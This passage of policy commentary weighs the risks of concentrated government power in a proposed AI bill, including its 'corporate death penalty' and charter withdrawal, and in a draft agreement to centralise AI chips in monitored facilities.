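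The Sanders–Casar bill carries a different risk because it would have one department write the rules, grant charters, monitor AI systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Gizmodo explains as forcible shutdown and legal dissolution. This power would be fairly safe if a court could use it only after a trial. But if the secretary could achieve nearly the same result by withdrawing a charter, companies would have a good reason never to embarrass the government. Congress faced a similar problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974.

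The draft agreement would also gather AI chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors could check them and a government could easily seize them. A president who wanted a secret superintelligence project would know where to find the hardware. The best safeguard is that China and the United States would watch each other, and each would have strong reason to expose the other's forbidden project. But this rivalry would do less to protect citizens from their own government. Chinese officials would have no reason to object if the American government used the chip register to harass journalists, and American officials might not mind much if China's government did the same. Americans could still go to court and vote in the next election, but China's courts answer to the ruling party.
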